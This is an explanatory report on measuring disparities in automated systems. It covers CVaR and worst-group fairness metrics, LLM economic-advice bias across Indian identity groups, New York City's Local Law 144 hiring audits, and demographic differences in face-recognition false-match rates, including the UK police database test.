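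Lum and colleagues warn that retraining a model to remove a disparity that isn't there can make it less useful to every group. But auditors who leave out small groups to avoid false alarms may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

The variance also can't show whether one group is far behind or many are slightly behind. One group 30 points below nineteen equal groups gives a variance of 45, and ten groups 13 points below the other ten give almost the same. An auditor who reports the variance should therefore also publish each group's rate.

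### The worst group or the worst three

The average result for the worst few groups is less sensitive to chance than the result for the single worst group. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on models that recognise the subject of an image. The groups were combinations of a subject and a visual style, not groups of people. In the training images, each subject appeared mostly in one style, so a model could learn to rely on the style and then fail on the rarer combinations.

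The researchers trained models with different settings and chose the best settings by overall accuracy, accuracy in the worst group, or average accuracy in the worst three groups. They then measured the chosen model's accuracy in its worst group on new images.

With 64 groups, choosing by the worst three gave the best result on five of six datasets. It beat choosing by the worst group by an average of four percentage points, mostly because of gains for birds (94.2% against 84.2%) and plants (66.9% against 59.5%). On four of the six datasets, choosing by the worst group gave a lower worst-group accuracy than choosing by overall accuracy. With 16 groups, choosing by the worst three beat choosing by the worst group on only three datasets.

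This is probably because the minimum of many noisy scores mostly reflects noise. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 4 is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, and the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below. On the hardest datasets, accuracy in the worst group was also close to zero whatever the settings, so the search could not use it to tell better settings from worse ones.

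A fixed number of groups also covers a different share of the total in audits of different sizes. The worst three are 75% of 4 groups but about 5% of 64. CVaR avoids this by fixing the share.

### Testing thousands of groups

Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and twenty define more than a million, too many for an audit to include 100 people from each. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues propose testing the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the gaps instead of the largest gap.

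The gap Δ(g) is the absolute difference between group g's rate and the average rate. The auditor gives each group a weight w(g), such as its share of the population, and the weights add up to 1. For a tail of size t, for example the worst tenth, the measure is

CVaR = (1/t) × the largest possible sum of w(g)Δ(g) over groups whose weights add up to no more than t.

The test distinguishes between a CVaR of zero and a CVaR of at least ε, a limit such as 0.1 that the auditor sets in advance. It doesn't estimate the CVaR itself.

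It does this through the variance between groups. If the groups in the worst tenth are on average 10 points from the overall rate, the variance must be at least 0.1 × 10², or 10 squared points. A variance near zero therefore rules out a large CVaR. The auditor can estimate the variance from just two people per group, without a good estimate of any single group's rate. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the product of their outcomes is on average the square of the group's rate. The auditor averages these products over the groups, subtracts the square of the overall rate, and checks whether the result exceeds tε²/2.

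Pairs of people from the same group accumulate quickly in a random sample, for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday. The number of people needed to test CVaR therefore grows with the square root of the number of groups, while the number needed to test the largest gap grows in direct proportion. Going from 100 to 10,000 equally common groups multiplies the sample needed by 100 for the largest gap but by no more than about 10 for CVaR. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also describe a method that picks groups first and then takes two people from each. If no single group has too much weight, the number of people this method needs doesn't depend on the number of groups.

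These growth rates don't give the number of people a particular audit needs. That number can also be large because ε or the tail is small. With the method that takes two people per group, halving ε multiplies it by sixteen, and halving the tail multiplies it by four.

One simulation had 1,024 equally common groups. A randomly chosen fifth of them had a rate of 5%, and the rest had a rate of 50%. The CVaR method detected the disparity almost perfectly with 100 people, while a test of the largest gap was still unreliable with 1,500. But a 45-point gap that affects one group in five is an easy case for CVaR.

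An auditor who tests CVaR instead of the largest gap can miss a large disparity confined to one group. Suppose one of 1,000 equally common groups is 50 points behind and the rest are level. The largest gap is 50 points, but the CVaR of the worst tenth is about half a point, so the system would probably pass. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overlook rare groups, and their guarantees cover only yes-or-no outcomes. The test also doesn't identify the groups responsible for a failure, and because it uses absolute gaps, a group that the system favours counts as much as one that it disfavours.

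### CVaR applied to the stability of explanations

*MESD* (Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity; Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses CVaR to compare explanations across intersectional groups. Unlike the written explanations in Veldanda's audit, these are lists of numbers from two programs, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input, such as income, influenced a model's decision. An explanation is stable if it hardly changes when the inputs change slightly.

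The software makes several slightly altered copies of a person's data and measures the distance between the original explanation and each copy's explanation. The person's stability score is the average of 1/(1 + distance) over the copies, so a score of 1 means the explanation did not change. The software then averages these scores within each group, separately for each true outcome. It moves each group's average towards the overall average, and small groups move the most. A group of n people keeps n/(n + λ) of its difference from the overall average, where the auditor chooses λ.

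The last step compares every pair of groups. If Sᵢ and Sⱼ are their stability scores, the disparity is Dᵢⱼ = |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| and the risk is Rᵢⱼ = 1 − min(Sᵢ, Sⱼ). Only pairs whose risk exceeds a threshold τ, set at a chosen percentile of all the risks, receive any weight:

MESD = Σ wᵢⱼDᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = max(Rᵢⱼ − τ, 0) / Σ max(R − τ, 0).

Popoola and Sheppard trained neural networks on three public datasets about credit, reoffending and income, with groups defined by two or three attributes such as race and sex. On the income data, a standard network had an MESD of 0.0012. A method that pushes the network towards equal rates of positive predictions reduced the largest gap in those rates from 0.305 to 0.064, but raised the MESD to 0.0043. Equalising outcomes can therefore make the stability of explanations less equal. However, this network was much less accurate than the standard one, which may partly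 explain the higher MESD.

The researchers' own training method had the lowest MESD on all three datasets. This is weak evidence for the method, because it searches for models with a low MESD, and the published algorithm compares candidates by their scores on the test data.

The reoffending result also depends heavily on one part of the data. The standard network's MESD averaged 0.0156 over five test splits (standard deviation 0.0293), compared with 0.0034 for the researchers' method. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can be nearly twice their mean only if one number makes up at least three quarters of the total. So the standard network's MESD was probably low on most splits and very high on one. The median would have made this clear.

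A more basic problem is that the formula can give an MESD of zero however unstable one group's explanations are. The group with the least stable explanations belongs to several pairs, which all share the highest risk. With four groups, these are three of the six pairs. If the auditor sets τ to select the worst 20% of pairs, τ equals that highest risk, no pair exceeds it, and the MESD is zero. The same happens with eight groups. The published scores are not zero, so they presumably come from a wider tail or a slightly different calculation.

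Popoola and Sheppard also say MESD resists noise better than the largest gap does. When they altered the inputs more strongly, MESD rose from 0.001 to 0.006 and the largest gap from 0.002 to 0.008. MESD rose slightly less in absolute terms, but it grew sixfold while the largest gap grew fourfold.

Results for small groups remain hard to interpret. In the reoffending data, one group had a stability of 0.65 before the adjustment for size, and the other three had 0.72 to 0.75. The paper attributes this gap to the group's small size in one place and treats it as a real disparity in another. The adjustment can't settle which is right, because it shrinks chance differences and real ones by the same proportion. If λ is 10, a group of 10 people loses half of its difference either way.

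### Whether the same groups keep losing

None of these measures shows whether the same group comes out worse each time. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) measured this separately from the size of the disparities. They used 39,150 prompts to ask nine models for economic advice, such as what salary an Indian engineering graduate should expect or what a freelancer should charge. Otherwise identical prompts mentioned different identifiers from a set of 87, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability and type of town or village. Half of the prompts were in English and half in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

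The size of a disparity is the absolute difference between two answers, divided by their average. Over all nine models, it averaged 20.2%. To measure consistency, the researchers ranked the identifiers in each category by the amount the model gave them, once for every combination of a user profile and a question wording. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's W. For m rankings of n identifiers, where Tᵢ is the sum of identifier i's ranks and T is the average of these sums,

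W = 12 Σ(Tᵢ − T)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose four prompts each rank three groups. If three prompts give the order A, B, C and the fourth gives C, B, A, the groups' ranks sum to 6, 8 and 10, and W is 0.25. Random rankings have an expected W of 1/m, where m is the number of rankings. In this study, 1/m is between 0.01 and 0.06.

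| Model | Mean disparity, both languages | Disparities above 10%, English | W, English | W, Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% | 0.270 | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 19.3% | 0.273 | 0.199 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 32.0% | 0.274 | 0.344 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 0.207 | 0.194 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 43.2% | 0.192 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 52.3% | 0.205 | 0.202 |
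| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.5% | 64.3% | 0.181 | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 49.0% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 77.5% | 0.115 | 0.124 |

Claude Haiku has the fewest disparities above 10%, but they must be large. Its mean disparity in English is 14.3%, although more than 80% of its pairs differ by 10% or less. The remaining pairs must therefore differ by at least 32% on average. For Gemini, this average can't be more than 33%, so its large disparities are more common but probably smaller.

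The models with the largest disparities are the least consistent in which groups they disadvantage. Claude Opus's disparities are about a third as large as Sarvam's, but its rankings agree much more, especially for type of town or village, where W reaches 0.541 in Hinglish. Nair and colleagues conclude that audits should report both the size of disparities and their consistency.

A model with a low W can still have a large consistent bias, because W measures the consistent share of the variation, not its amount. If the answers behaved like the ranks, the spread due to the identifiers would be √W times the total spread. In English, that would be 52% of the total for Claude Opus and 34% for Sarvam, but Sarvam's total is about three times as large, so its consistent part could be larger.

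Another test suggests that much of Sarvam's ordering depends on the wording of the question. The researchers compared the rankings from different wordings and took the lowest correlation in each setting. In English, these lowest correlations averaged 0.53 for Claude Opus but −0.08 for Sarvam and 0.03 for DeepSeek. A user of Sarvam may get very different advice after mentioning a religion or caste, but which groups lose out often changes with the wording.

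Even consistent rankings should be interpreted with care. The study has no baseline of repeated prompts, so part of the 20.2% is probably random variation. Random variation would not produce a consistent ranking, but the wording of an identifier might. A higher number is not always better for the group. Several models advised freelancers to charge customers from large cities more than customers from villages, which is worse for the city customers. The direction is clearer for disability, since several models gave lower amounts when the user mentioned an intellectual disability than when the user had no disability.

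Nair and colleagues also report the largest gap between any two identifiers in each category. There are 30 regional identities and 5 genders, so if the averages were equally noisy, chance alone would make the largest regional gap about 1.8 times the largest gender gap. W is more useful for deciding which of these gaps deserve attention.

### Giving the worst-off extra weight

Suppose a company can make only one of two improvements to system X. The first reduces each of the ten disparities by one point, which lowers the mean from 5 to 4 and the CVaR of the worst 20% from 17.5 to 16.5. The second reduces only the largest disparity, by five points, which lowers the mean to 4.5 and the CVaR to 15. If the company judges systems by a weighted average of the two measures, it has to make an ethical choice about the weights, and it should choose the second improvement whenever CVaR has more than a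 quarter of the weight.

One reason to favour the worst-off is that harm can grow faster than the disparity. Making one patient with a heart attack wait an extra thirty minutes is probably much worse than making thirty patients wait an extra minute each. Another reason is that large groups outweigh small ones in a mean. If a group that makes up 1% of users loses 30 points, the overall mean changes by only 0.3 points, and a company that tracks the mean has little reason to act. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Popoola and Sheppard use a different idea from Rawls, that fair procedures treat similar people similarly, to argue that unequal explanations are unfair even when the decisions are equal.

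The main objection to a rule that considers only the worst-off group is that it would accept any loss to the other groups for the smallest gain to that one. Giving the worst-off extra but limited weight avoids this extreme, though someone must still decide how much a point is worth to each group. A company can also reduce a disparity by making the better-treated group worse off, which helps nobody. To guard against this, an auditor should look at how well each group does as well as the gaps between them.

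Another practical objection is that giving extra weight to the worst group can direct money to whichever small group looked worst in the sample by chance. This is a reason to collect more data about that group before redesigning the system, but not a reason to ignore small groups.

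## New York City's hiring-audit law: what a median-based test leaves out

Most auditors can choose which measure of disparity to publish, but auditors of hiring software in New York City must publish certain statistics. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. For tools that score applicants, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The comparison doesn't include how far above or below the median applicants score, so two groups can look equal even if half of one group scores close to zero.

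### What an audit must contain

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer or employment agency may use a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

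The rules apply even if the tool only screens résumés at an early stage. But they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives a score and an interview equal weight seems to be exempt.

For tools that select applicants, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. A category's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

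For tools that score applicants, the scoring rate replaces the selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of people in a category who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is the category's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for intersectional categories such as Hispanic women. The department's examples have 2, 7 and 14 categories respectively, for a total of 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. Readers can therefore usually work out the missing ratio. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race was unknown.

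### From average scores to the median

The first draft of the rules, published in September 2022, compared average scores. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Proposes New Rules to Clarify Law* (2022) quotes the definition, which divides a category's average score by the highest-scoring category's average. The median first appeared that December, in the department's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). The notice attributes the change to issues raised in public comments and gives no statistical reason.

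When the department invited comments on the second draft, Holistic AI, which audits hiring tools, warned that the new measure could give misleading results for score distributions with two peaks, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. The department kept the median in the final rules, which took effect on 5 July 2023.

Suppose group A scores 40, 45, 55 and 60, and group B scores 5, 10, 55 and 60. The median of all eight scores is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. The mean score is 50 for group A and 32.5 for group B, a ratio of 0.65, so the first draft's test would have shown a large disparity.

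Whether this disparity affects anyone's chances depends on the employer's cut-off.

| Cut-off score | Group A passing | Group B passing | Group B's rate ÷ group A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 42 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

An employer who interviews everyone scoring above 50 treats the groups equally, but one who uses the tool only to remove the weakest applicants, with a cut-off of 30, rejects half of group B and nobody in group A. Ranking can also disadvantage group B. The groups share the top four places equally, but the next two both go to group A.

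The median test can also miss disparities among the highest scores. Suppose the scores of two equal-sized groups follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The median test gives an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the lower-scoring group's selection rate is 0.60 times the other group's.

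The median is the better choice when a few odd scores would distort the mean. Suppose both groups score 40, 45, 55 and 60, but the software records group B's 60 as 600. Group B's mean becomes 185, and the ratio of group A's mean to group B's falls from 1 to 0.27. Both scoring rates are still 50%, because half of each group scores above the overall median.

The ratio of means also depends on where the scale starts. In the first example, adding 100 points to every score would raise the ratio from 0.65 to 0.88 without changing the ranking or the scoring rates.

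In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI compared the measures using real scores from ten models. A recruitment company supplied the scores, along with sex and ethnicity data for 77,460 candidates. The company's cut-off was 50 out of 100. The researchers calculated impact ratios by sex and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons, and used 0.8 as the limit.

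In four of the 20 comparisons, the median test and the company's cut-off gave different results on whether a group fell below the limit. In three of them, the median test missed a low ratio at the cut-off. One of these differences was small (0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off), but in another, candidates with two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the fourth comparison, the group fell below the limit only on the median test.

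The ratio of mean scores was even less sensitive, never falling below 0.84 in these four comparisons. For Black candidates under one model, it was 0.84, compared with 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the cut-off. The change from means to medians may therefore have made the city's test stricter in practice, although it has the opposite effect for groups A and B. When most scores are well above zero, the ratio of means can be close to 1 even if the gap between groups is substantial.

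Filippi and colleagues propose checking every possible cut-off. One of their measures averages the impact ratio over all cut-offs, and another gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates under the same model, the ratio met that threshold at only 33% of cut-offs. Filippi and colleagues recommend that when an employer has a fixed cut-off, the tool be tested at that cut-off, which is simpler and closer to what happens to applicants.

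### The four-fifths guideline and very small categories

The limit of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths guideline, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is not the legal standard for discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

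Local Law 144 has no pass mark. In the department's example of a scoring audit, 10 of the 14 intersectional categories have ratios below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer who published these figures would have met the audit requirement.

The guideline also uses the ratio of selection rates, so a small gap can score worse than a large one. Rates of 10% and 7% differ by 3 percentage points and give a ratio of 0.70, while rates of 90% and 73% differ by 17 points and give 0.81.

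Small categories often produce low ratios by chance. In the department's example of a selection audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this category, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because these women make up 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants, the auditor could leave out their ratio, and readers would lose little reliable information.

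But the 2% limit is a share of the data, while noise depends on the number of people. The scoring example has only 168 applicants, so a category of four men makes up 2.4% and the auditor can't exclude it. Three of the four score above the median, which ties the category for the highest scoring rate, and the auditor divides all the other rates by that one.

In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,500. If the tool selected 30% of them and 50% of the most selected category, the ratio would be 0.60. The margin of error on the 30% would be only about 2 points, so the low ratio would reflect a real disparity rather than noise. Setting the cutoff as a number of people instead of a percentage, and reporting a margin of error for each ratio, would better separate real disparities from noise.

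The exclusion affects some groups much more than others. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often gave no impact ratio for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, or for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons involving race or intersectional categories, not sex alone.

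Gerchick and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of the impact ratios in 13 audit reports were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% figure because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios will include at least one below 0.8. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence that half of the tools are biased.

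Missing data makes the ratios harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change each ratio. If the tool selected s of the n applicants known to be in a category, and x other applicants have no recorded category, the category's true selection rate could be anywhere between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

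The department's selection example has 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Native American or Alaska Native women, the ratio for that category could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84. If the same is done for each category, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one category. When they instead assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

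Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rules allow test data when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. These random scores have the same distribution in every group, so the ratios will be close to 1 in a large enough sample, whatever the tool does.

An audit may also combine data from several employers and jobs, which can hide large disparities in a few positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose models then recommended some of them. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

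The researchers then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correction for multiple testing, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants.

Even within this tail, the harm was concentrated. Bommasani and colleagues report that 23.3% of positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants. That percentage must refer to the affected positions, which would be about 19 of 82. An audit that pooled all the positions would have reported only the ratio of 0.90.

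The data come from 2018 to 2022, before the city's rules took effect, and cover employers and applicants in many countries, so they don't measure how common the problem is in New York. But pooling is still legal there, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance for Local Law 144 doesn't address how pooled ratios differ from ratios for single positions.

### Enforcement and the law's status in late 2026

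Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others haven't necessarily broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall within its definition. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit was required to have one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". As of June 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

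In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among other problems, the department had handled complaints poorly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement but agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their article appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts the bias audits the law requires.

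The law was still in force in November 2026, and the department had become better able to enforce it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has given the department more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, was emphasising enforcement of existing laws.

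Federal policy is less certain. A 2025 executive order questioned the theory that a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, which is the legal basis for the four-fifths guideline. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's consequences were still unclear.

Stricter enforcement in New York should produce more audits, but employers could still comply by running a median test on pooled data. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees.

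## Face recognition: error rates that differ by large factors

In hiring, a disparity can depend on where the employer sets the cut-off. Face recognition also relies on a cut-off, but usually an extreme one, where modest differences between groups lead to very large differences in error rates. In a test of the algorithm that British police use to search for suspects, photographs of Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as photographs of white women.

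### Why one threshold gives different error rates

A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score exceeds it. A false match, or false positive, is a match between photographs of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

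A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, while a police search compares one photograph with a whole database. A false-match rate of 0.00003, or one in about 33,000, may be acceptable at a passport gate. In a search of 19 million photographs, the same rate would produce about 570 false matches.

Thresholds therefore have to be strict, which lowers false-match rates but increases the ratio between groups' rates. Suppose one group's scores for photographs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. The false-match rate is then about 0.003%. If another group's scores are one standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold is only three standard deviations above that group's average, and the rate is 0.135%, about 43 times as high. With a threshold two standard deviations above the first group's average, the rates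 would be 2.3% and 15.9%, a ratio of only 7.

The false match rate also depends on who is compared with whom. Two young women from the same region usually look more alike than a young woman and an old man, so a test that pairs people at random makes mostly easy comparisons. With ten equally common groups and false matches only within a group, random pairing would give a tenth of the within-group rate. A database search is closer to within-group comparison because it returns the most similar faces, which mostly belong to the same group as the person in the photograph.

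### What NIST found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies and universities submit. NIST (2019) found that false-positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates often varied by less than a factor of 3. False positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe.

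NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results last updated in March 2025, gives different causes for the two kinds of error. False negatives depend heavily on image quality. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, because some people's faces are similar. An algorithm may also score one group's faces as more alike than another's, which can happen when its training data contains too few photographs of the first group.

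For the current results, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false-match rate of 0.00003. It then compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using 50 groups (two sexes, five age groups and five regions).

Even the top-performing system as of March 2025 reportedly had a false-positive rate 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. The figure is from the Federation of American Scientists, as cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. These appear to be the two extremes of the 50 groups, so most groups would differ by much less.

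Some algorithms do much better than this. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a report from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, examined the 17 most accurate algorithms in NIST's 2019 data. With thresholds that gave white men a false-positive rate of 0.01%, more than half of these algorithms had rates of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. This is good evidence that large differences are not inevitable. But the comparison leaves out Black women, who had the highest false-positive rate in the later British test.

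### Summarising many rates in one number

A buyer can't easily compare hundreds of algorithms using 50 rates for each. NIST addressed this in Part 8 of its face recognition evaluation, published in 2022. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, much of the draft of Part 8 explained different statistics for measuring bias. NIST's results page now gives five main summaries.

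The first measure divides the highest rate by the lowest. The second divides the highest rate by the ordinary mean, and the third divides it by the geometric mean, which for n groups is the nth root of the product of their rates. The fourth divides each rate by the geometric mean, takes the base-10 logarithm of each result, and averages the absolute values. The fifth is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In its usual form, it is half the average absolute difference between the rates of two randomly chosen groups, divided by the mean rate.

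The table applies these summaries to four invented algorithms, each tested on four groups.

| Algorithm | False-match rates in the four groups | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ geometric mean | Highest ÷ ordinary mean | Average log distance | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.00001, 0.00001, 0.00001, 0.001 | 100 | 32 | 3.9 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| K | 0.00001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 100 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
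| L | 0.00001, 0.00001, 0.00001, 0.01 | 1,000 | 178 | 4.0 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| M | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.01 | 100 | 32 | 3.9 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

For J, the geometric mean is 0.000032 and the ordinary mean is 0.00026. The ordinary mean is much higher because nearly all of it comes from the worst group. Dividing the worst group's error rate by the ordinary mean therefore makes that group look less exceptional, and the ratio can never exceed the number of groups. L's worst group fares ten times as badly as J's, but the ratio is only 4.0 for L, compared with 3.9 for J. The Gini coefficient also has a ceiling, 0.75 with four groups.

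The ratio to the geometric mean does distinguish J from L, but it makes K look much better than J, although three groups have the high rate in K and only one does in J. The ratio of highest to lowest is the same for J and K because it leaves out the groups in between. The average log distance is also the same for both, because it doesn't distinguish one unusually bad group from one unusually good one.

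If the test finds no false matches in one group, the lowest rate and the geometric mean are both zero, so ratios that divide by either are undefined. All five summaries also ignore the overall level of error. M has ten times as many false matches as J in every group, but the two get identical results. A buyer so needs the rates themselves, or at least the highest one, alongside any summary.

### The test of the UK police database

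The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. Police run about 25,000 face searches of it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. They submit a photograph of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, and receive a list of similar faces. This is retrospective face recognition, which differs from live face recognition, where cameras scan a crowd.

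The Home Office commissioned a test of the search algorithm, made by Cognitec, and published the results on 4 December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some were in the style of custody images, and others were selfies or pictures taken with a phone or digital camera. The laboratory searched for the volunteers' faces among about 180,000 real custody images, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

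In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and the algorithm ranked that photograph first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any face scoring above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the share of these 3,914 searches with at least one false positive, except in the last row, which gives the share of the 3,513 searches that found the right person.

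| Group | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right person found, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% |

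At a threshold of 0.80, the average error rate was 2.7%, which is far from typical of any ethnic group. The rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% figure itself combines very different rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%, or 3.7 times the overall average).

As in the bell-curve example, the ratios grow as the threshold rises, but the gaps shrink. Black women's false positive rate was about 5 times that of white women at 0.70, 12 times at 0.75 and almost 100 times at 0.80. Over the same range, the gap fell from 57 percentage points to 10. An official who looked only at ratios would conclude that the higher threshold was worse, although it reduced false positives for every group.

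The factor of almost 100 is also very imprecise, because white women's rate of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.1 points. An error that large suggests that all of their false positives came from one volunteer. The difference between white people and the other two groups is still highly significant.

False positives were also unevenly spread within groups. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs for these searches. The standard error for the 60 Black women was 2.6 points, which implies that their individual rates had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If every photograph had the same 9.9% chance of a false positive, the standard deviation would have been only about 10 points. So some women probably had repeated false positives, while many others had few or none.

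### Whose faces come up

A false positive could make a suspect of the person in the database whose face comes up, but it doesn't harm the person in the submitted photograph. The laboratory therefore also estimated whose faces would come up first if the people in the submitted photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales.

At a threshold of 0.70, white men made up 29% of the false top matches, Asian men 27%, Black men 16% and Black women 9%. But white men made up about 69% of the arrests in the laboratory's data, Asian men 7% and Black women 1%. Black women's share of the false matches was therefore about nine times their share of the arrests. The laboratory notes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. White men, for instance, were the largest group among the false matches despite having the lowest error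 rate.

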